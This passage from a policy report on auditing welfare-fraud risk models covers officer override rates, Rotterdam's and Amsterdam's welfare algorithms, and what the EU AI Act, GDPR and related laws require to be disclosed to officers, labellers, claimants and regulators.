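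Auditors should also compare each officer's decisions on busy and quiet days. If the same officer rejects 25% of cash-income flags when she has 20 claims to review and 10% when she has 40, she may be accepting flags to save time. But busy days could also bring different claims, for example at the end of a tax year. The comparison is more reliable if software assigns claims to officers at random.

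A low override rate, like the one in Spain's Viogén system, doesn't show whether the model is good or officers have stopped checking its flags. Three imaginary offices, each with 1,000 flags, show why auditors need other evidence. A flag is right if the claim is fraudulent. The auditors also plant some old claims that investigators have already cleared, with false flags attached:

| | Office A | Office B | Office C |
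|---|---|---|---|
| Flags that are wrong | 60 | 60 | 600 |
| Flags that officers reject | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Accepted flags that turn out to be right | 99% | 94% | 40% |
| Planted false flags that officers reject | 80% | 5% | 5% |

Office A has a good model and careful officers. Office B has an equally good model, but its officers reject one flag in 20 more or less at random. Office C has officers like B's and a bad model. The override rate can't distinguish the three offices, and the success rate of accepted flags barely distinguishes A from B. The planted claims do distinguish A from B, as long as they resemble the model's real mistakes. The office must not send the planted claims to investigators again.

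A high rate is equally ambiguous, because officers may be correcting a bad model or ignoring a good one. Research on judges who use risk scores shows that people don't always defer to them. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, concludes that the scores have had at most a very modest effect and that the available evidence doesn't suggest over-reliance. It cites work by Stevenson and Doleac in which the effect of recommendations shrank over time. It also calls for longer studies and notes that workload and ways of thinking affect how people respond to software. Judges have more independence than most benefits officers, so the finding may not apply to officers.

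### Asking operators and labellers

Auditors can't tell from logs what people are able to find out, so they would ask officers and labellers the three questions of visibility. Quizzing them on what they remember wouldn't be enough.

The auditors could give each officer the number of one of her old decisions and an hour to find out what happened to it, using only the tools and contacts she normally has. The auditors would already know the answer from the forward trace. An officer might be confident and wrong, or she might ask the data team and get a correct answer in ten minutes.

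Labellers need more protection in these interviews. The vendor would have to promise in writing that its confidentiality agreement doesn't stop labellers from talking to the auditors, and its managers shouldn't choose who is interviewed or attend the interviews. Labellers who left because they disliked the work would be missing unless the auditors traced them too. The interviews would show whether people could get answers, but a labeller's guess about how her votes affected a claimant would not be evidence of the effect.

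### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

Rotterdam pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people. Between 2017 and 2021, the city used a machine-learning model to rank them by risk, and investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers a year on average. The consultancy Accenture helped build the model. Lighthouse Reports (2023), an investigative newsroom, examined it with WIRED after making more than 100 freedom of information requests across a dozen countries.

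Braun, Constantaras and colleagues report in *Suspicion Machines Methodology* that Rotterdam released its source code and a list of variables, and later the trained model. The city refused to release the training data because of privacy concerns, but it sent charts of the data in a web file. The file's code turned out to contain the real data, without names. Feathers (2023) observes in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that most municipalities disclose less.

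Of the model's 315 variables, 54 came from caseworkers' subjective assessments, according to *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), the Pulitzer Center's copy of the WIRED article. Caseworkers could write general comments about a person, but the system converted any comment to 1 and a blank field to 0. "Shows desire to achieve results" therefore had the same effect as "shows no desire to achieve results". The caseworkers' manual didn't mention that the risk model used their notes, or that it treated praise and criticism alike. A caseworker who relied on the manual couldn't have answered even the first question of visibility, whether the city reused her notes.

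The reporters could partly answer the third question, what difference a choice made, by changing one fact at a time and running the model again. They started with a typical Rotterdam man and gave him some characteristics of a recent migrant, such as speaking Arabic and living with roommates in a mostly migrant neighbourhood. When they then changed his record to say that his caseworker doubted he would find a job, he moved 3,290 places closer to an investigation. People with poor Dutch were less likely to have comments in fields such as "attitude", and leaving these fields blank slightly raised the imaginary migrant's score.

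These tests show how a caseworker's assessment affected the person it described. Assessments could also affect other people, because the model learned from the files of 12,707 people whom the city had investigated. Some had been selected at random, and others through anonymous tips or themed investigations, such as checks on all the men in one postcode. Investigators had found a breach of the rules in about half the cases, compared with about 21% in a random sample of recipients. The label for a breach covered both honest mistakes and deliberate fraud.

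The data included only 52 people under 27, while a representative set would have had about 880. Yet age affected the scores more than any other variable, and the model rated young people as riskier. Those ratings depended on the 52 cases and on whatever had led the city to select them.

Braun and colleagues couldn't test this further because Rotterdam withheld the labels that recorded who had broken the rules and didn't say how it had selected each person. The reporters could show, for instance, that the model flagged people who struggled with Dutch about 2.2 times as often as those who spoke it well, but not whether the first group had broken the rules more often. They also couldn't trace how one tip-off affected later scores. Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had reached similar conclusions. It had stopped using the model in 2021, after an external review.

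### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid Rotterdam's mistakes. Its model, Smart Check, was meant to take over from caseworkers the initial decision about which welfare applications need an investigation. It used 15 variables, excluded gender and nationality, and was trained on 3,400 past investigations, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). More than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation-worthy", although caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the people on benefits. The city admitted that the label was open to subjective interpretation.

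The city first ran the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, and had experts reinvestigate the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports published the results by nationality:

| First model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

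The second row suggests bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the third suggests the opposite. The city chose to equalise the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

The city reweighted the training data by applicants' nationality. It gave less weight to cases where a non-Western applicant had been worth investigating, and more weight to similar cases with Western applicants. For applicants who hadn't been worth investigating, it did the reverse. This changed the influence of past investigators' findings but not the findings themselves, so an investigator who looked up her old case would have seen no difference.

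In the repeated test, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. But the gap between parents and other applicants grew, and so did the gap in the share of flags that were wrong.

The city then tried the model on nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023. This time, it wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports found that the pilot mostly led to more investigations and was hardly better at finding applications that deserved one. But on openresearch.amsterdam, the city describes the model as apparently better than the old method, with fewer false alarms, and calls the bias analysis inconclusive. According to both, the city stopped the project because it couldn't rule out discrimination.

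The sources also disagree about how the pilot worked. The Pulitzer Center's article describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports' methodology states that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, which left nothing to compare the model with. Independent decisions on the same applications would have helped show whether the model was better.

Amsterdam tested its caseworkers before the pilot, which organisations rarely do. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The reweighted model made mistakes in the same direction during the pilot, but the published figures don't establish why. After cancelling Smart Check, the city went back to screening by caseworkers. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 had postponed it several times.

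The city couldn't give the reporters individual records for privacy reasons, so the reporters designed the tests, and the city ran them and returned totals for each group. This let outsiders check real outcomes, but they had to trust the city's figures. The city also couldn't recreate its original division of the data into training and test sets, and its new results for the reweighted model differed somewhat from those in its own bias report. If an organisation can't rebuild the dataset behind a model, its auditors can't reliably follow a single decision through it.

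### Recent checks on suppliers and staff

Other examinations covered parts of the chain. The DWP's 2025 fairness assessment used employees' refusals but didn't test what employees knew about how their decisions were used. For their 2026 audit, Tighanimine and colleagues obtained African content moderators' employment papers but didn't follow any moderator's decision into a training set. They would have needed records from the outsourcing firms or their clients to do that.

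### Independence

Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they examine, and that an audit can become a way to manage the organisation's reputation. Hiring outsiders doesn't fully solve this, because the organisation still pays them and sets their task. Amsterdam consulted its data protection officer, a city privacy commission and the consultancy Deloitte, whose contract cost €35,000. All three approved Smart Check before the pilot. They weren't necessarily careless, since the bias in the live pilot hadn't appeared yet.

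The benefits office could make its audit more independent by letting the auditors choose the samples and report directly to an outside body, such as a parliamentary committee. If the office has to run tests for the auditors, as Amsterdam did, the auditors could include a file of invented claims whose correct totals they already know. Wrong totals would reveal a mistake in the office's method, though a dishonest office could still alter the results for real claims.

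### When documents replace tests

An office under pressure may find it easier to produce documents than to run tests. Rotterdam's code included a script to check whether groups such as women were over-represented among the high scorers. The city confirmed that it never ran this script, though it ran similar tests. An auditor who ticked a box for "code includes a bias test" would have given the wrong impression. Raji and colleagues advise against yes-or-no questions for this reason and suggest asking engineers to describe what they did.

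Smart Check had plenty of documents too. Its *Researchworthiness* page in the Dutch Algorithm Register lists several impact assessments and includes a promise of measures against excessive trust in the model, along with a claim that the model judges applications better than staff. That claim was still there in September 2025, almost two years after the city cancelled the project, although the page marks the system as out of use. The page doesn't include the pilot's results.

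Too many documents can also hide a problem. Cobbe and colleagues use the term "strategic opacity" for deliberately presenting information in a form that people can't use. The benefits office might give its auditors 4,000 pages of policies, including a training guide that correctly describes how the data team reuses officers' decisions. The auditors should still ask ten officers to each find out what happened to one of their own decisions.

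## What the law requires to be recorded and disclosed

So far, the benefits office has kept records and invited auditors by choice. If it is in an EU country, the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) make some of this compulsory. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, and the GDPR covers information about identifiable people. Their disclosure rules mostly serve regulators and the people whom decisions affect. The AI Act does not expressly require anyone to tell an officer that her decisions will train the next model, or to tell a labeller what her labels are for. The GDPR may entitle each of them to some of this information.

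### The AI Act's timetable

Most of the relevant duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. Annex III, one of the Act's lists of such systems, includes those that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits. The Act exempts some preparatory tools, but a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, according to the text in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER III*. Scoring claimants for possible fraud is profiling, so the exemption doesn't cover the office's model, even if the model only helps prepare an officer's decision.

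The Act divides the duties between the provider, who develops a system or has it developed under its own name, and the deployer, who uses it. If the office buys a finished product, the software company is the provider and the office is the deployer. The office can become a provider too if its data team substantially modifies the model. Reed and colleagues find these terms unhelpful and would use "deployer" only for firms that adapt somebody else's model before passing it on.

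In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus. According to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the official text, the high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) attribute the later dates to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national supervision.

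The Act covers a system already in use on the starting date only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A public authority that launches its model in 2027 might therefore avoid these duties for more than two and a half years after they start. It isn't obvious whether retraining the same model every year would count as a significant change.

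### Operators

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's current consolidated text of the Act, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their abilities and limits, interpret and override their outputs, and stop them. These people must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. These requirements would help an officer with the claim in front of her. She could reasonably argue that she can't properly understand a model's limits without knowing that it learns from her and her colleagues, but a provider could equally read the article as requiring only a manual on error rates and the override button.

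Deployers have a separate duty to notify staff. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, employers must tell workers' representatives and affected workers when they use a high-risk system in the workplace. The notice goes to workers who are subject to the system. An officer operates the fraud model, and claimants are subject to it, so the office may not have to notify her unless it also uses the system to assess her work. Even then, the notice wouldn't have to mention retraining.

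Training could also help staff see the effects of their data choices, but the Omnibus weakened the relevant duty. Article 4 used to require organisations to ensure that their staff had enough "AI literacy", meaning the knowledge to use AI sensibly. Organisations must now take measures to support its development, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. According to the recitals, the stricter duty didn't suit every organisation and burdened smaller firms. The office could still spend five minutes of a training session on what happens to rejected flags, but the new duty doesn't require it.

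The Act requires providers to monitor their systems after launch, and the European Commission's *Recital 155* gives learning from experience as one reason. The law firm DLA Piper advises organisations to record and analyse overrides, and to use patterns of disagreement in monitoring, training and updates to the model or its rules. This is sensible advice, but following it would turn more officers' decisions into data choices, and organisations would have no matching duty to tell the officers.

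Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires developers of systems that continue to learn after launch to reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, according to the text published by the Future of Life Institute. A model that a data team retrains once a year may or may not count as continuing to learn. Article 10 partly covers this case, because it requires providers to examine training data for bias, especially where outputs influence future inputs. Both articles aim to correct feedback loops, which a provider can do without involving the officers whose decisions help create them.

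The GDPR may help officers more. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that a candidate's exam answers are the candidate's personal data, and accepted that an examiner's comments on them are also information about the examiner. By analogy, a rejection stored under an officer's staff code is information about her as well as the claimant. The office would then have to tell her why it keeps the record, and tell her before using it for a new purpose. She could also ask for a copy.

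This argument extends the ruling from exams to training data. The office could try to avoid it by removing staff codes before building the dataset. It might also give a vague notice that it uses staff records "to improve services". At best, the officer would learn that the office reuses her decisions and for what purpose (the first two questions of visibility), but not what difference they made.

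The amended AI Act still lets national governments keep or adopt laws that give workers more protection when employers use AI, and it allows collective agreements that do the same (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A union could therefore negotiate for notice before each retraining of an AI system.

### Labellers

The European Commission's *Article 10* requires providers of high-risk systems to manage their data properly, and it explicitly mentions labelling, cleaning and combining them. Providers must consider where the data came from, what the data are supposed to measure, and what is missing. For personal data, they must also consider the original reason for collecting them. According to VDE, a German engineering association, the Act's technical documentation must include labelling and cleaning procedures and version tracking.

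These duties could fix the problem with creased pages. A provider that must write down what "inconsistent" measures may notice that it covers both contradictions and bad scans. But the documentation goes to the authorities, and Article 10 doesn't require anyone to show it to labellers or explain the purpose to them. A provider could describe the labelling instructions perfectly while labellers still see only one page at a time and a project nickname.

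The EU's Platform Work Directive covers labellers as workers if they work through platforms that use automated systems to organise paid work, as it does people who deliver meals. EU countries must write it into national law by 2 December 2026. A platform must tell its workers which data it collects about them, which decisions its systems make or support, and which factors matter most in those decisions. Workers can ask for an explanation of a decision, and a human must make any decision to suspend or close an account. If a platform refuses to pay a worker or restricts her account, it must give written reasons. She can request a review, and the platform must answer within two weeks.

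Under the directive, the labeller who recognised rent books could find out that the platform offers less work to people who often disagree with the majority, and could challenge a decision to restrict her account. But the directive covers how the platform manages her, so she could learn how it calculates her rating and still not know that her labels train a fraud model. It also covers only work done in the EU, so it doesn't help a transcriber in Kenya, even if the platform and the client are both European.

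The GDPR covers some of these workers, since it applies to a vendor established in the EU wherever its workers live. Tighanimine and colleagues relied on EU data rights to obtain African moderators' employment papers. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the Court of Justice ruled that a person can normally ask exactly who has received her data, not just what kinds of organisation. If a vendor delivers labels with a code for each worker, a labeller could argue that the client has received her data and ask for the client's name. The vendor might answer that the client can't identify her, or that the name is a trade secret. If the vendor merged five votes into one label before delivery, she would have a much weaker case.

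China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, address labelling work more directly. They apply to companies whose services generate text, images and similar material for the public. Companies that label data while developing these services must write clear and specific labelling rules, train their labellers and check samples of the labels for accuracy. If the authorities inspect a service, the company must explain its labelling rules and the sources of its training data. Article 10 of the AI Act covers labelling practices but doesn't expressly require training for labellers. Trained labellers with clear rules might have known what to do with a creased page. But the Chinese rules are meant to make labels accurate and lawful, and don't require a company to tell labellers which product they are working on. They also wouldn't cover the office's fraud model, because it doesn't generate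 content.

### Affected people

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. Exceptions include decisions that national law authorises with suitable safeguards. Article 22 doesn't apply if a human is meaningfully involved, so a claimant's rights depend partly on what the officer does.

In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the Court of Justice considered whether producing a credit score counts as an automated decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a bank a score for a woman who was then refused a loan. It told her the score and roughly how it calculated such scores, but refused to reveal how it weighted the information. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient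 "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, people could be unable to get an explanation, because the agency would deny having decided anything and the bank wouldn't have the information to explain the score.

The same reasoning could apply to the fraud flag. If officers accept almost every flag, producing the flag may be the real decision, in which case the claimant can demand the protections for automated decisions. The judgment doesn't set a minimum acceptance rate, and a high rate can also mean that the model is good.

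*Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, sets out more detailed tests. The authority planned to publish a revised version later that year. The draft says officers should be able to consider relevant facts that the model doesn't use, and that they need enough time and the power to reject an output without fear of punishment. It warns that a screen offering only yes or no can limit their judgement, and that a red risk score can suggest guilt. It cites an Austrian ruling that organisations must train staff not to adopt a system's results uncritically. It also reports that a trainer in Poland's jobcentres warned staff not to correct the algorithm's results because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves.

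Under these tests, the officer was doing her job well when she rejected a flag because she knew the landlord. She used a fact that the model didn't have, but the log doesn't record it, so the office couldn't prove that she used it. Her discretion makes her involvement meaningful in law, but it can also distort the next model unless the office records her reasons and investigates some of the claims whose flags were rejected.

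Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests counting rejections as a starting point for investigation, planting misleading outputs to see whether staff notice, and giving staff feedback on their accuracy. It wants organisations to be able to adjust an algorithm in response to what staff report, and recognises that monitoring can make staff less willing to question the algorithm. The draft lists many training topics, from the most important inputs to common errors, but not the use of officers' everyday decisions as training data.

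The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote Britain's version of Article 22. It treats a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it, and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can make regulations about which kinds of involvement count. The Act allows more automated decisions than before, but sets tighter limits on those that use sensitive information such as health data. An organisation that makes a significant automated decision must tell the person about it, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention.

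The test of meaningful human involvement is awkward to apply to the DWP's advances model. Employees never see the model's score, so they can't defer to it, which makes their involvement seem meaningful. But because they don't know the model exists, they also can't allow for its faults. Whether or not their involvement counts as meaningful, the law's safeguards are for the applicant, so an employee gains no right to find out that the department uses her refusals to evaluate the model.

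The AI Act adds a right to an explanation even if a human made the final decision. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* reproduces the provision, which covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of most systems listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

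It is unclear whether claimants can use this right yet. Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* gives its starting date as 2 August 2026, and the Omnibus didn't change that date. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postponed until December 2027 the rules that classify systems as high-risk. An office that receives a request today could reply that no system is legally high-risk yet. The claimant could answer that legislators would have postponed Article 86 too if they had wanted to delay the right.

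People also disagree about how much an explanation should contain. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that an explanation should help people recognise when their rights have been violated, and should include the system's purpose and the specific data used. The Court of Justice took a similar approach to the GDPR in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), after a phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court required an intelligible account of how her data had been used, and suggested that it might be enough to explain how different data would have changed the result. It also ruled that a company can't refuse to explain simply by citing trade secrets, but must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which weighs both sides' interests.

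The man with the creased tenancy agreement could learn from such an explanation that a clean copy would have lowered his score, and he could then send one. But the explanation covers how his own data affected his result, and these rules don't clearly entitle him to learn how other people's choices shaped the model.

### Regulators

National authorities can learn the most. Under the AI Act, they can obtain a provider's technical documentation and the data it used to train, validate and test a high-risk system. The Omnibus clarified that bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, can request information through the authority that supervises AI systems, which must obtain it from the provider or deployer if necessary.

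The Act's logging rules are less helpful for tracing a data choice. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* says a high-risk system must automatically record events that help people identify risks and monitor its operation. Only systems that recognise faces or other biological traits at a distance must log who checked a result. The appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* says the Act doesn't specify what data most logs should contain. It suggests giving each dataset and each training run a unique number, which would let an analyst trace a model back to its data. The office could do this, or it could decide that a list of scores and times is enough.

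An officer's decision may not be in the log, because Article 12 covers events in the AI system and the office might store "accept" and "reject" in separate case software. Deployers must keep the system's logs for a period appropriate to its purpose, and at least six months. If the office considers six months appropriate, it could delete the log of a February decision in August, before the next annual retraining. A regulator could object that a system retrained every year needs longer records, but the six-month minimum doesn't itself require them.

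Regulators also need information from suppliers. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system to make written agreements with companies that supply services or components used in it, specifying the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. The Omnibus made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. A labelling vendor arguably supplies such a service, so the software company could use the agreement to demand individual votes and labelling instructions. If the platform that the vendor hires is not a party to the agreement, the software company would depend on the vendor to pass on its demands.

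The Omnibus lets deployers, as well as providers, use sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias if no other data would work. They must delete these data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Deletion protects claimants, but it may prevent a later auditor from repeating the bias test.

### What people in the benefits office would still not learn

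Suppose the year is 2031, all these rules apply, and the office and its suppliers do what the law clearly requires and nothing more:

| Person | What they could learn | What they would still not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Officer | How to interpret and override a flag, and possibly why the office keeps her decisions | That a rejection becomes a "not fraud" label, and whether her team's decisions changed later scores |
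| Labeller on a platform in the EU | How the platform rates her and why it restricted her account | That her labels train a fraud model, and whether her colleagues outvoted her |
| Labeller outside the EU | What data an EU vendor holds about her, if she asks | The purpose of her labels and how the platform's rating system works |
| Data team | Where the data came from, how the vendor labelled them and any known gaps | What labellers noticed but couldn't record, and the truth about claims that nobody investigated |
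| Claimant | That the office used an AI system, what role it played and the main reasons for the decision | That labellers had no category for creased pages, and that earlier officers' habits raised his score |
| Regulator | What the documentation, the training data and the remaining logs contain | Officers' unrecorded reasons, and labellers' individual votes if the vendor didn't keep them |
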